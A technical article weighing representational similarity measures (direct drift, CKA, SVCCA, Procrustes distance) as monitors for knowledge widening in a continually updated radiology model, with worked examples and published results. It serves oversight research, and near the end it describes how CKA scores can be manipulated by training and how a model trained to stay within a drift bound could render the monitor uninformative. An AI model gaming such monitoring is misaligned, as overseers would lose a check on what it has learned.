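# Representational similarity measures as detectors of widening knowledge in specialised models

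## Comparing snapshots of a specialised model

Representational similarity measures are statistics that compare the internal activity of two neural networks, or of one network at two points in time, on the same inputs. A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each made up of units that produce numbers called activations. Researchers developed the measures mostly to study training, for instance to find out whether two networks that start from different random weights end up alike, or which layers settle first. The measures could also be used for monitoring. If a model keeps learning after release, its operator can save copies of its weights at intervals, called snapshots, and compare the activations of an early snapshot with those of a late one. The result measures how far the model's internals have moved. It is harder to establish whether it also measures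 how much more the model knows about the world.

### A radiology model that learns in use

Suppose a group of hospitals runs a model that reads chest radiographs and drafts the reports. Its developers trained it almost entirely on radiographs and radiology reports, and evaluators tested it before release. Since then, the hospitals have updated it monthly on new images and radiologists' corrected versions of its drafts. They keep a snapshot of the model from each month.

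Part of the case for trusting a specialised model is that it knows little outside its job. To do serious damage elsewhere, it would need other knowledge, such as how people break into computer networks or how its own overseers work. A model that has learned only about chests lacks this knowledge, so evaluators can set aside a whole class of harms without testing for each one and spend their time on misread scans. This argument doesn't cover harms within the field, such as a missed tumour, which can also be serious. Nor does it apply to specialised models adapted from general-purpose ones, since they had general knowledge from the start.

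The argument also applies only to the weights that the evaluators tested. Corrected radiology reports mention drugs, operations, patients' jobs, and sometimes text that a radiologist pasted in by mistake. A model that trains on these reports every month may learn about some of these things after the evaluation has ended.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the same problem in a coding assistant. Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. The test results then hold until the next version, because user input doesn't change the weights. They no longer hold for an assistant whose weights update with every accepted or rejected suggestion. In the paper's example, the assistant learns exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities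 for legitimate reasons, and the capability test from before release now describes an earlier model. This can happen without anyone intending it. The operator can't undo it by deleting a file, as they could with a document the model looks up, because the information is in the weights and no method reliably removes it. The paper is concerned with dangerous capability in general rather than breadth of knowledge, but the same mechanism applies to both.

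Because the hospitals update monthly rather than continuously, they could in principle repeat the whole evaluation after each update. That is expensive, and they would rather know which months need it. One of the responses that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests, "drift bounds", would suit them. A deployed model must stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and re-evaluation starts automatically if it strays further. The Initiative adds that none of its suggestions is fully developed. In particular, it doesn't specify which distance to measure, and the usefulness of a bound depends on that choice.

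### What may have changed

If the March and September snapshots of the radiology model differ, the difference could have at least four causes, and only one of them undermines the argument from narrowness.

*Knowledge widening* means the model has gained usable information about subjects outside the field its developers built it for. The radiology model might have learned drug doses from the corrected reports, or something about the hospitals' computer systems. Widening need not be dangerous. Most information about drug doses, for example, is harmless in this setting. Widening matters because the reason for not testing the model no longer holds.

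The model may instead have improved within its own field. This *in-domain refinement* includes both learning new distinctions, such as telling two kinds of pneumonia apart, and changing how much weight the model gives to old ones. The border between refinement and widening is not sharp, and someone has to decide where to draw it because no formula can. For example, a radiology model that learns that the heart drug amiodarone can scar the lungs has refined its knowledge of radiology, but if it goes on to learn the drug's doses and interactions, it has begun to widen.

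*Reparameterisation* changes how a network encodes information without changing the information. If two units swap roles and the next layer's weights swap to match, the two units' activations change but the network's outputs stay the same. Something similar happens gradually in networks that keep learning. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained an image classifier on a sequence of tasks while replaying stored examples of the earlier ones. Its activations on images from the first task kept shifting, although its accuracy on that task stayed high.

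Finally, training a neural network on new material tends to overwrite old material, which is called *forgetting*. A model trained on few children's scans this year may get worse at reading them. Forgetting is also a problem, but a hospital that mistook it for widening knowledge would call in the wrong evaluators.

In practice a single month's update probably contains some of each.

### Why an operator might want one number

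The direct way to look for new knowledge is to ask the model questions with known answers, but somebody has to choose the topics. The hospitals would think of pharmacology, since drug names appear throughout the reports. They might well not think of their own network layout, and they most need to catch the widening that nobody planned for.

To compare two snapshots, the operator runs the same inputs through both, records the units' activations, and computes a similarity score. This needs no answer key and, at first sight, no list of subjects to test. It costs little compared with an expert evaluation, and because the score is a single number, a rule can set a threshold for it.

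Comparing snapshots might also give early warning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that internal changes might be detectable before they show in behaviour, and that behavioural tests can only sample a very large space of possible inputs. Its argument concerns monitoring known mechanisms, such as the features that make a model refuse a harmful request. A similarity score over a whole layer is much less specific and does not identify the new content, which other, more laborious methods try to do. However, an operator can use the score without first finding any mechanism.

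### Collecting the activations

All the measures below start from a *probe set*, a fixed collection of inputs that the operator runs through every snapshot. For each layer of interest, this gives a table of numbers, called the layer's *representation*, with one row per probe input and one column per unit. With 2,000 probe radiographs and a layer of 512 units, the table has 2,000 rows and 512 columns. Row 17 comes from the same image in both the March and September tables, and any comparison relies on that pairing.

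Each row can represent a whole input or one part of it. A layer of an image network often produces a grid of activations for each picture, with one set per position. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) point out in *SVCCA* that when the two tables come from the same layer at different times, the positions correspond exactly, so each position can have its own row. For text, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, gave every token (a word or piece of a word) its own row, which produced 75,804 rows from 3,000 sentences. Either choice is fine as long as it is the same for every snapshot.

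If the probe set is too small, some similarity measures can't detect changes in the model. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a measure is unaffected by every invertible linear transformation of the activations, and the layer has at least as many units as there are probe inputs, then the measure gives the same score to all representations of full rank (those in which no probe input's activations are a linear combination of the others'). An operator with 500 radiographs and a layer of 1,024 units could apply such a measure every month and get the same score however much the model had changed.

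The contents of the probe set matter even more. Activations on chest radiographs show how the model now handles chest radiographs. If it has also learned drug doses, which it doesn't need for reading radiographs, that knowledge may leave little trace in the table. The two most obvious designs are both in use. Si and Qin used held-out examples from the first task their network learned, which for the hospitals would mean radiographs. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, wanted to know whether updates were eroding a language model's general abilities. Because nobody can observe all of a model's world knowledge, Wu used a fixed set of mathematics and code inputs as a proxy. The hospitals' equivalent would be a mix of text and images from elsewhere.

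This weakens the claim that an operator need not guess the new subject. A probe set of radiographs requires no guess, but drift on it is most naturally interpreted as refinement or forgetting. A miscellaneous probe set is better suited to detecting widening, but someone has to guess what to include. The guess can be looser than in a test with questions and answers, since a probe only has to activate the relevant part of the network. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) similarly warn that two models' outputs can agree on one set of inputs because those inputs are easy, but differ on unfamiliar ones.

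Whatever the design, the probes have to stay out of the training data, because their activations are no longer a neutral basis for comparing snapshots once the model has trained on them.

### Direct drift

We write $X$ for the table from the earlier snapshot and $Y$ for the table from the later one, with $x_i$ and $y_i$ for their rows for probe input $i$. *Geometric drift* is the general term for any dissimilarity between $X$ and $Y$, and it means little without a specified measure.

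The simplest measure subtracts one table from the other. *Direct drift*, in the form that Wu uses, is

$$r = \frac{\lVert Y-X\rVert_F}{\lVert X\rVert_F} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i-x_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2}}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A value of 0.3 means that the typical activation vector has moved by about 30% of its original length. Wu is careful to add that this is a percentage of representation change and not of lost knowledge.

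A vector can move by growing or by turning. If an input's vector becomes $\rho$ times as long, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between old and new, its squared relative drift is exactly

$$(\rho-1)^2 + 2\rho(1-c).$$

Even a modest turn produces a large drift. A vector that grows by 10% without turning has drifted by 10%, while one that keeps its length but turns by about 26 degrees, to a cosine of 0.9, has drifted by 45%. In one experiment, Si and Qin report drift as one minus the average cosine, which measures only turning.

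### Measures that align first

Swapping two units produces a large direct drift. The other three measures avoid this in different ways. All three first centre the tables by subtracting each column's mean, so adding a constant to a unit's activations makes no difference. From here on, $X$ and $Y$ are the centred tables.

*Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is the measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks:

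$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

CKA compares inputs with each other within each snapshot, then compares the snapshots. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ has one row and one column per probe input, and each entry is the dot product of two inputs' activation vectors, which is large when the network responds to both in the same way. $YY^{\top}$ is the same table of similarities for the later snapshot. CKA is the cosine between the two tables when each is written as a list of numbers. The formula above gives the same value with smaller matrices, because $\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2$ equals the dot product of the two lists. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the pattern of similarities is the same up to scale. The measure of drift is $1-\mathrm{CKA}$.

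Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite the formula in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a representation varies, in order of how much variance each one explains. Treat each component as a list with one entry per probe input. Let $a_i$ be the amount of variation along the $i$-th component of $X$, $b_j$ the amount along the $j$-th component of $Y$, and $\theta_{ij}$ the angle between those two lists. The numerator is then

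$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\cos^2\theta_{ij}.$$

CKA weights each match between a direction in the old snapshot and a direction in the new one in proportion to the variance that both explain. This is deliberate, because directions that explain little variance are often noise, but it also makes CKA slow to detect a new feature that occupies such a direction.

*SVCCA*, short for singular vector canonical correlation analysis, comes from Raghu and colleagues and takes two steps. The first discards noise: for each snapshot it keeps just enough principal components to explain 99% of the variance. The second step looks for the weighted sum of the directions kept from $X$ and the weighted sum of those kept from $Y$ that correlate most strongly across the probe inputs. It records the correlation $\rho_1$, then looks for the next-best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the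 average,

$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i,$$

where $k$ is the number of directions kept from whichever snapshot keeps fewer. Once a direction has survived the first step, its size no longer matters. A direction that explains 2% of the variance counts as much in the average as one that explains 40%.

*Procrustes distance* is the oldest of the three. Psychometricians solved the underlying problem in general form in 1966: given two tables, find the rotation or reflection of one that brings it as close as possible to the other. The normalised version first divides each centred table by its own Frobenius norm, so that both have size 1. Then

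$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F^2 \;=\; 2-2\,\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*$$

where $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches space along its main directions). Nobody has to search for the best $Q$, because it comes straight out of the singular value decomposition of $X^{\top}Y$. The distance is 0 when one table is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, and Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, who use this squared form, give its range as 0 to 2. It is a close relative of CKA. Both depend on the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$, but CKA sums their squares where Procrustes distance sums the values themselves, and squaring favours the largest.

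Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined the code behind five research papers and needed twelve names to distinguish the measures that all five called CKA. The variants differ in how they measure similarity between inputs, how they correct for a small sample and whether they convert the result to an angle, and their scores on the same pair of tables can be far apart. A rule such as "re-evaluate if CKA falls below 0.9" therefore needs to specify which variant it uses.

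### What each measure ignores

A measure is *invariant* to a transformation if applying the transformation to the activations leaves the score unchanged. A measure's inventors decide in advance, through its invariances, which changes to treat as harmless.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Reordering of units | Uniform scaling | General invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct drift | Registers | Registers | Registers | Registers |
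| Linear CKA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Registers |
| SVCCA | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores only if the first step keeps the same directions |
| Procrustes distance, normalised | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Registers |

Reordering is a special case of rotation and reflection, so a measure unaffected by rotation and reflection is also unaffected by reordering. Procrustes distance is unaffected by scaling only because of the normalisation. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that scaling does change the unnormalised version.

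The last column is where people disagree. A general invertible linear map may stretch some directions and squash others, so long as it flattens none completely. Raghu and colleagues wanted a measure to ignore all such maps, and there is a decent argument for that. If the activations change from $X$ to $XA$, the next layer can change its weights from $W$ to $A^{-1}W$, and the product is what it was. Nothing downstream can tell the difference. (They describe SVCCA as having this invariance. Kornblith and colleagues point out that it does so only on the condition in the table, because stretching can change which directions make it into the top 99%.)

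Kornblith and colleagues think this is too permissive. Apart from the trouble with small probe sets, they observe that stretching affects training, since gradient descent learns first along the directions of greatest variance. Networks that start from different random weights also tend to agree on which directions are large, so size seems to carry information that a measure should keep. Rotations, by contrast, preserve every distance and angle between inputs, and in simple cases they don't affect training.

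They backed the argument with a test on ten copies of a small image network that differed only in their random starting weights. Each layer should be most similar to its counterpart in another copy. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the better of two versions of SVCCA. However, on Transformer encoders, a type of network for text, SVCCA did about as well as CKA. The test also concerns networks from separate training runs, whereas the hospitals' snapshots all descend from one run, so picking out the right layer is not a problem for them.

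Whether a rotation is harmless also depends on whether later layers can adapt to it. Wu's updates leave the model's final layer frozen, and that layer reads fixed directions in the activations, so rotating the activations changes the outputs. Wu therefore relies on direct drift and uses CKA as a side check. If the whole network can adapt, later layers can compensate for the rotation, and direct drift will be large even though almost nothing meaningful has changed. So the right measure depends on which parts of the model the monthly update can change.

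### A small worked case

A toy example shows how differently the measures can behave. It has a layer with three units and a probe set of four images. In the old snapshot, the images have activations (2, 0, 0), (−2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), so the third unit is always zero. The scores below are what the formulas give for five possible changes.

| Change | Direct drift | Linear CKA | SVCCA | Procrustes distance |
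|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter-turn in the plane of the first two units | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| All activations double | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Only the second unit's activations double | 0.45 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| The third unit becomes active: +1 for the first two images, −1 for the other two | 0.63 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| The same change in reverse: the third unit falls silent | 0.53 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

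Only in the fourth row does the layer gain information. Before the change, no *linear probe* (a simple linear classifier trained on activations to test what information can be read from them) could separate the first two images from the other two. Afterwards, the third unit alone separates them. Yet direct drift is largest for the quarter-turn, which adds no information. CKA falls further when the second unit's activations only grow larger than when the new distinction appears, while Procrustes distance is greater for the new distinction. SVCCA stays at 1 in every row. Larger activations in the second unit don't change it because both directions survive its first step, and the new distinction doesn't change it because it averages over only as many directions as the snapshot with fewer directions has.

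An example with four images and three units doesn't establish anything about real networks, and other numbers would give other orderings. But it does show that, under these formulas, a change that adds no new information can score higher than one that does.

The last two rows matter most for the hospitals. CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance are all symmetric, so swapping $X$ and $Y$ doesn't change the score. A snapshot that has gained a distinction is as far from the original as one that has lost the same distinction. No threshold on any of the three can therefore separate learning from forgetting, whatever the probe set, without other evidence of which way the change went. Direct drift gives different values in the two directions, but only because it divides by the size of the earlier table.

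### What is left to explain

An obvious objection to reading drift as knowledge is that the model may only have re-encoded what it already knew. CKA and normalised Procrustes distance answer much of this objection, because they show no change if September's activations are just March's with the units reordered, or rotated or uniformly scaled. Si and Qin found the same tendency in their image network, where the pattern of similarities between inputs, as measured by CKA, was much more stable than the individual activation vectors. However, both measures still register uneven stretching, as in the third row of the toy table, and any re-encoding that is not linear.

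Refinement and forgetting are harder to distinguish from widening knowledge. Both change the information in a representation, so a similarity measure should register them, and no choice of invariance will remove their effect. The radiology model could get the same score after a month in which it learned to tell two pneumonias apart, a month in which it got worse at reading children's scans, or a month in which it learned some pharmacology.

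Ding and colleagues evaluate how similarity measures behave in practice by treating each one as a kind of statistical test. A measure should respond to changes that affect what a representation can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity). They collect representations that differ in known ways and choose one, $A$, as a reference. For every other representation $B$, they compute the distance $d(A,B)$ and the difference $|f(A)-f(B)|$ in some functional score $f$, such as the accuracy of a linear probe. A measure does well if the distances and the differences in $f$ rank the representations in a similar order. They do not expect perfect agreement, since a distance has to respond to every important kind of variation and $f$ captures only one.

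For the hospitals, $f$ would be the amount that the model knows outside radiology. They do not have that figure and hoped to use drift as a proxy for it. Evidence that drift tracks $f$ therefore has to come from networks whose training researchers controlled, so that they know independently what the networks learned and when. They also need a *noise floor*, the drift that appears when nothing of interest differs. Ding and colleagues take theirs from networks that differ only in random seed. The hospitals could get a more suitable one by running the same month's update twice from the same snapshot, with the data in a different order.

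A candidate measure should show drift above the noise floor when the model's knowledge widens, and low drift when the model has only refined, re-encoded or forgotten what it already knew.

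## Small new features and large harmless changes

Suppose the hospitals run a probe set of old radiology reports through the March snapshot, and the activations in one layer vary along only two directions. One follows how cloudy the lungs are, and the other follows the size of the heart. By September the layer has changed in one of two ways. In change A, it also varies weakly with whether a drug dose in the report is too high. In change B, the model has learned nothing new, but the layer, which used to vary strongly with cloudiness and weakly with heart size, now does the reverse. Only change A widens the model's knowledge, so a useful measure would show more drift for A. CKA and Procrustes distance both show more drift for B, and SVCCA shows none for either.

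### Two changes to one layer

The *energy* of a direction is the sum of the squared centred activations along it. This is $a_i$ in the component form of CKA.

| | Cloudiness | Heart size | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| September, change A | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| September, change B | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The three signals are uncorrelated across the probe reports, so $\cos^2\theta_{ij}$ is 1 when a direction meets itself and 0 otherwise. With $a_i$ for the March energies and $b_i$ for the September ones, CKA becomes

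$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

For change A this is

$$\frac{10\cdot 10+5\cdot 5+0\cdot 1}{\sqrt{10^2+5^2}\,\sqrt{10^2+5^2+1^2}}=\frac{125}{\sqrt{125\cdot 126}}=0.996,$$

and for change B

$$\frac{10\cdot 5+5\cdot 10}{\sqrt{10^2+5^2}\,\sqrt{5^2+10^2}}=\frac{100}{125}=0.80.$$

Procrustes distance is easier to compare with CKA as a similarity, $s=1-d/2$, so that 1 again means a perfect match. Because the signals are uncorrelated, the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$ are $\sqrt{a_i b_i}$, and normalisation divides them by the sizes of the two tables:

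$$s=\frac{\sum_i\sqrt{a_i b_i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i}}.$$

Change A gives $(10+5+0)/\sqrt{15\cdot 16}=15/15.49=0.968$. Change B gives $(\sqrt{50}+\sqrt{50})/\sqrt{15\cdot 15}=14.14/15=0.943$.

The drug signal has 1/16 of the energy in its snapshot, about 6%, so SVCCA's first step, which discards at most 1%, keeps it. For change A, SVCCA therefore compares two old directions with three new ones. The two best-matched pairs both have a correlation of 1. SVCCA averages over the smaller number of directions, two, so the score is 1.000. For change B, it compares two directions with the same two directions, and the score is also 1.000.

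The drift measured as $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ is 0.004 for the new knowledge and 0.20 for the swap, fifty times as much. The Procrustes distances are 0.064 and 0.114, respectively. Direct drift is also larger for the swap, at 0.34 compared with 0.26 for the new knowledge, if the drug signal appears on a previously silent unit and the other signals stay where they were.

Giving the drug signal more energy would change the ordering, but the energy required differs greatly between the two measures. CKA would fall below 0.80 only once the drug signal's energy reached about 8.4, well above that of heart size in March. Procrustes similarity would fall below 0.943 at an energy of about 1.9. Dividing SVCCA's sum by the larger number of directions would also put the changes in the right order, with change A scoring 0.67 and change B 1.00. But it would penalise every additional direction that survives the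 first step, including directions that contain only noise.

If the next layer compensates for the swap, the swap is a reparameterisation. If not, heart size now has more influence on the reports, which is in-domain refinement and may deserve a check by a radiologist. Either way, the model has learned nothing outside radiology. A network can also shift energy between signals without changing the strength of any single unit. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that duplicated features change CKA. If extra units start to copy the heart-size signal, its energy grows although the layer contains no more information.

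### Why a faint feature counts for so little

For a new, uncorrelated direction of small energy $e$, the two formulas above reduce to

$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{e^2}{2\sum_i a_i^2},\qquad 1-s\approx\frac{e}{2\sum_i a_i}.$$

If the energy of the new signal halves, Procrustes drift also halves, while CKA drift falls to a quarter.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived the same contrast from a different change. They took a table of activations, replaced one principal component with random noise of equal variance, and compared the result with the original. If $\lambda_i$ is the energy of component $i$ and component $k$ is the one they replaced, then

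$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad s\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

The scores they computed on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains followed these formulas closely.

If noise replaces the heart-size signal in the March snapshot, the formulas give a CKA of 100/125, or 0.80, the same as for the harmless swap. An operator who looked only at CKA therefore couldn't tell whether the model had lost its representation of heart size altogether or had merely strengthened it at the expense of cloudiness. Procrustes similarity does distinguish the two cases, with 0.667 for the loss and 0.943 for the swap.

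The squaring also makes the composition of the probe set more important. Suppose the drug signal is active only for reports that mention a dose. If the share of these reports in the probe set falls from 10% to 1%, the signal's energy falls to roughly a tenth of its former value and the CKA drift to roughly a hundredth. In a miscellaneous probe set, each subject accounts for only a small share of the inputs, so new knowledge of any one subject has very little effect on CKA.

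CKA's weighting is a problem when low-variance directions hold useful information. To test whether they do, Cloos and colleagues adjusted a table of random numbers step by step until it scored as similar as possible to a set of neural recordings from monkeys. Along the way they checked which of the recordings' principal components had appeared in the table, and whether a linear classifier could read from it what the monkey was doing. When they maximised CKA, the low-variance components appeared only at scores close to 1. For recordings from one experiment, in which monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of a field of dots, tables with a CKA near 1 still contained less information about the monkey's task than the recordings did.

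They also found that no single score counted as good for every dataset. A Procrustes-based score above 0.5 may be enough for one set of brain recordings, while another needed more than 0.8. These are recordings rather than snapshots of a model, but there is no obvious reason for a threshold to transfer better between two hospitals' models, or between two layers of the same model.

One remedy is to convert the score to an angle with the arccosine, which spreads out values near 1. Cloos and colleagues find that this makes CKA more sensitive to low-variance components. The conversion would make small drifts easier to see on a chart, but it preserves order, so change B would still rank above change A.

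### Changes that preserve the order of distances

A swap of two signals changes which reports are closest to each other. Other changes don't. For example, the later snapshot might compress large distances more than small ones, so that every pair of reports that used to be closer together than another pair still is. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, call the function that turns old distances into new ones a *monotone link*. They consider a later set of distances that equals a link applied to the earlier ones, plus random noise. For a large probe set, and when both effects are small,

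$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\approx\bigl(1-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{link}}\bigr)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\varsigma^2},$$

where $\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{link}}$ is the score with the link alone, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\varsigma$ is the overall spread of the distances after the link. Noise a tenth as large as the spread lowers CKA by only about 0.005. The authors summarise this by saying that CKA responds to the link at zeroth order and to the noise at second order. In other words, the link's effect remains in full when the noise shrinks to nothing.

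The theorem assumes that the noise in each distance is independent of the noise in the others. A learned feature doesn't fit this assumption, because the drug signal moves all the reports with excessive doses away from all the others in a regular pattern. The theorem is therefore not a general proof that CKA favours harmless changes. The drug signal's effect on CKA is also second order, but that follows from the calculation for change A, not from the theorem. A mild link also lowers CKA only slightly, because CKA is a cosine and cosines change slowly near 1.

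CKA can fall substantially while every input keeps the same nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues prove this for an idealised model of contrastive learning, a kind of training that pulls related inputs together and pushes unrelated ones apart. Two learners with different training objectives end up with the same ordering of distances, but one set of distances is a curved function of the other, and the CKA between the learners stays below 1 however much data they have. An operator could check for this case by also counting how many nearest neighbours each probe input keeps, because the count stays the same when the distances differ only by such a function.

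### Deleting components from BERT

The two-direction layer is artificial, and in a real network the directions that change might be the large ones. Ding and colleagues ran the most direct test, applying their sensitivity and specificity method to BERT, a language model with 768 units in each layer. They trained ten copies from different random seeds, then deleted the smallest principal components from each copy's activations at 14 levels, from none to 767 of the 768. This gave 140 representations for each of the five layers they tested.

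The functional score $f$ was the accuracy of a linear probe that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The reference was the representation with the most accurate probe. The table gives Spearman rank correlations for this test and the others. A value of 1 means that ranking the representations by distance gives the same order as ranking them by functional difference, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

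| What varied | Functional score | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Seed and layer depth | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and layer depth | Question-answering probe | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
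| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Training seed (image network) | Accuracy on corrupted photographs | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

PWCCA, or projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, is related to SVCCA but gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the layer's activity. Ding and colleagues did not test SVCCA. The last row follows their paper's appendix, which lists each kind of corruption separately, because their main table prints those figures in the wrong columns.

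CKA does worst in the first row, as its squared weighting would suggest. Ding and colleagues also tested how many components they could delete from BERT's last layer before each measure showed a change larger than the distance between two copies with different seeds. With PWCCA they could delete about 55%, which lowered the probe's accuracy from 80% to 75%. With Procrustes distance they could delete about 85%, and accuracy fell to 70%. With CKA they could delete 97%, and accuracy fell to 63%. Guessing scores 50% on this task, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing before CKA showed a change larger than the difference between seeds.

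The hospitals' own noise floor, measured from two runs of the same update, should be much lower, so using it would let CKA detect the loss of components sooner. But a lower floor wouldn't help with the two changes above, because both could exceed it and the harmless one would still look larger.

The rows on layer depth favour CKA. Their representations came from all twelve layers of the ten copies, and probe accuracy depended much more on the layer than on the seed. PWCCA did worse because it is very sensitive to the seed. It placed layer 7 in one copy further from layer 7 in another copy than from any other layer in its own network. Ding and colleagues suggest that random seeds add noise mainly to the unimportant components, and that measures based on canonical correlation give those components too much weight. So the weighting that makes CKA miss faint features also filters out much of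 this noise. Procrustes distance is a compromise between CKA and PWCCA, and it came close to the best measure in all three probing tests on BERT.

The correlations of 0.75 and 0.87 come from deletion, which is an unusually favourable test of drift as a proxy for knowledge. Deletion only removes information, in a fixed order, so within one copy of BERT distance and lost accuracy should rise together under almost any sensible measure. The first row therefore supports using a similarity measure to detect information loss, at least when the functional score is known to depend on what is lost. It provides much less evidence about whether drift would separate a new feature from a reweighting of old ones, because the experiment did not add a faint feature or deliberately reweight existing ones without loss.

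### Behaviour on inputs outside the probe set

The lower rows are closer to the hospitals' problem because the researchers compared drift on ordinary inputs with behaviour on unusual ones. A hospital might similarly measure drift on radiographs to try to detect changes in a model's knowledge of pharmacology.

The HANS test used 100 copies of BERT with the same pre-training, each fine-tuned with a different seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did similarly well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on HANS, which contains pairs that models tend to get wrong if they rely on shared words. Distances between the copies' activations on ordinary sentences correlated with their differences in HANS accuracy, at about 0.5. In the last layer, however, the correlation was only 0.19 for CKA, against 0.47 for Procrustes distance and 0.57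 for PWCCA. This is the most encouraging result for monitoring drift with a narrow probe set, because it shows that activations on familiar inputs can contain information about how a model will behave on unfamiliar ones.

The result did not hold up when pre-training varied as well. The correlations were between 0.20 and 0.25 on antonyms and mostly indistinguishable from chance on numerical reasoning. Ding and colleagues trained 100 small image networks from different seeds and tested them on photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur or snow. The average correlation was about 0.06. For altered contrast it was negative, meaning that networks further from the reference in Procrustes distance tended to be closer to it in accuracy. They note that accuracy varied less in these tests than on HANS, which leaves less variation for any measure to predict. A hospital would probably face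 the same difficulty, because its model's knowledge is likely to widen only a little in one month.

### Moving a few points

In all of these experiments a measure failed to respond enough to an important change. CKA can also respond far too much to an unimportant one. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some of the inputs' activation vectors all shift by the same amount in the same direction while the rest stay put. Let $\rho$ be the smaller group's share of the inputs. As the shift grows without limit, CKA between the old and new tables tends to

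$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\text{mean of the smaller group}\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $D$ is the *effective dimension* of the original table, roughly the number of directions that have a substantial share of its variance. (For the March snapshot it is 225/125, or 1.8.) In a table of 10,000 inputs with an effective dimension of 25, moving one input of typical length far enough would lower CKA to about 0.0005. This happens because the dot product of that input with itself grows with the square of the shift, until it far outweighs all the other entries in the table of similarities.

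They confirmed this on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations of 10,000 images in the last layer before the output, and it was right about 91% of the time. They then shifted the activations of all the images in one class in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell quickly towards 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both sets with more than 90% accuracy. The shift added no new distinction, since the class was already separable from the others. Shifting a single image also lowered CKA, but only when the shift was very large.

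An operator could check whether a few inputs account for most of the drift by recomputing the score without the inputs that moved furthest. If a whole class has moved, the drift would be harder to dismiss this way, because genuine learning might also produce a new cluster of inputs.

In another experiment, Davari and colleagues trained the network to produce whatever pattern of CKA scores they chose between its layers, while keeping its outputs as close as possible to the originals. They could make the first and last layers look alike, make all the layers look different, or produce patterns shaped like a Christmas tree and a goblin, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. These scores compared layers of one network rather than snapshots, and the researchers manipulated them deliberately. Hospitals that only measure drift would not run into this by accident, but if a developer trained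 a model to stay within its drift bound, the score could stop being informative.

High CKA scores can mislead too. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained to classify the photographs, one that had memorised random labels for them, and one that was untrained. CKA between the networks' early layers was high, even though their filters looked completely different and linear probes showed that the layers were not equally useful. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit CKA, and that the changes they describe may never arise in many applications. They recommend using several measures together.

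### Too few probe inputs

CKA is also biased upward when the probe set is finite. The diagonal of the similarity table holds each input's similarity to itself, which is large and positive in both snapshots whatever the network has learned. These entries raise the score even when the rest of the table doesn't match, and they make up a larger part of the total when the probe set is small.

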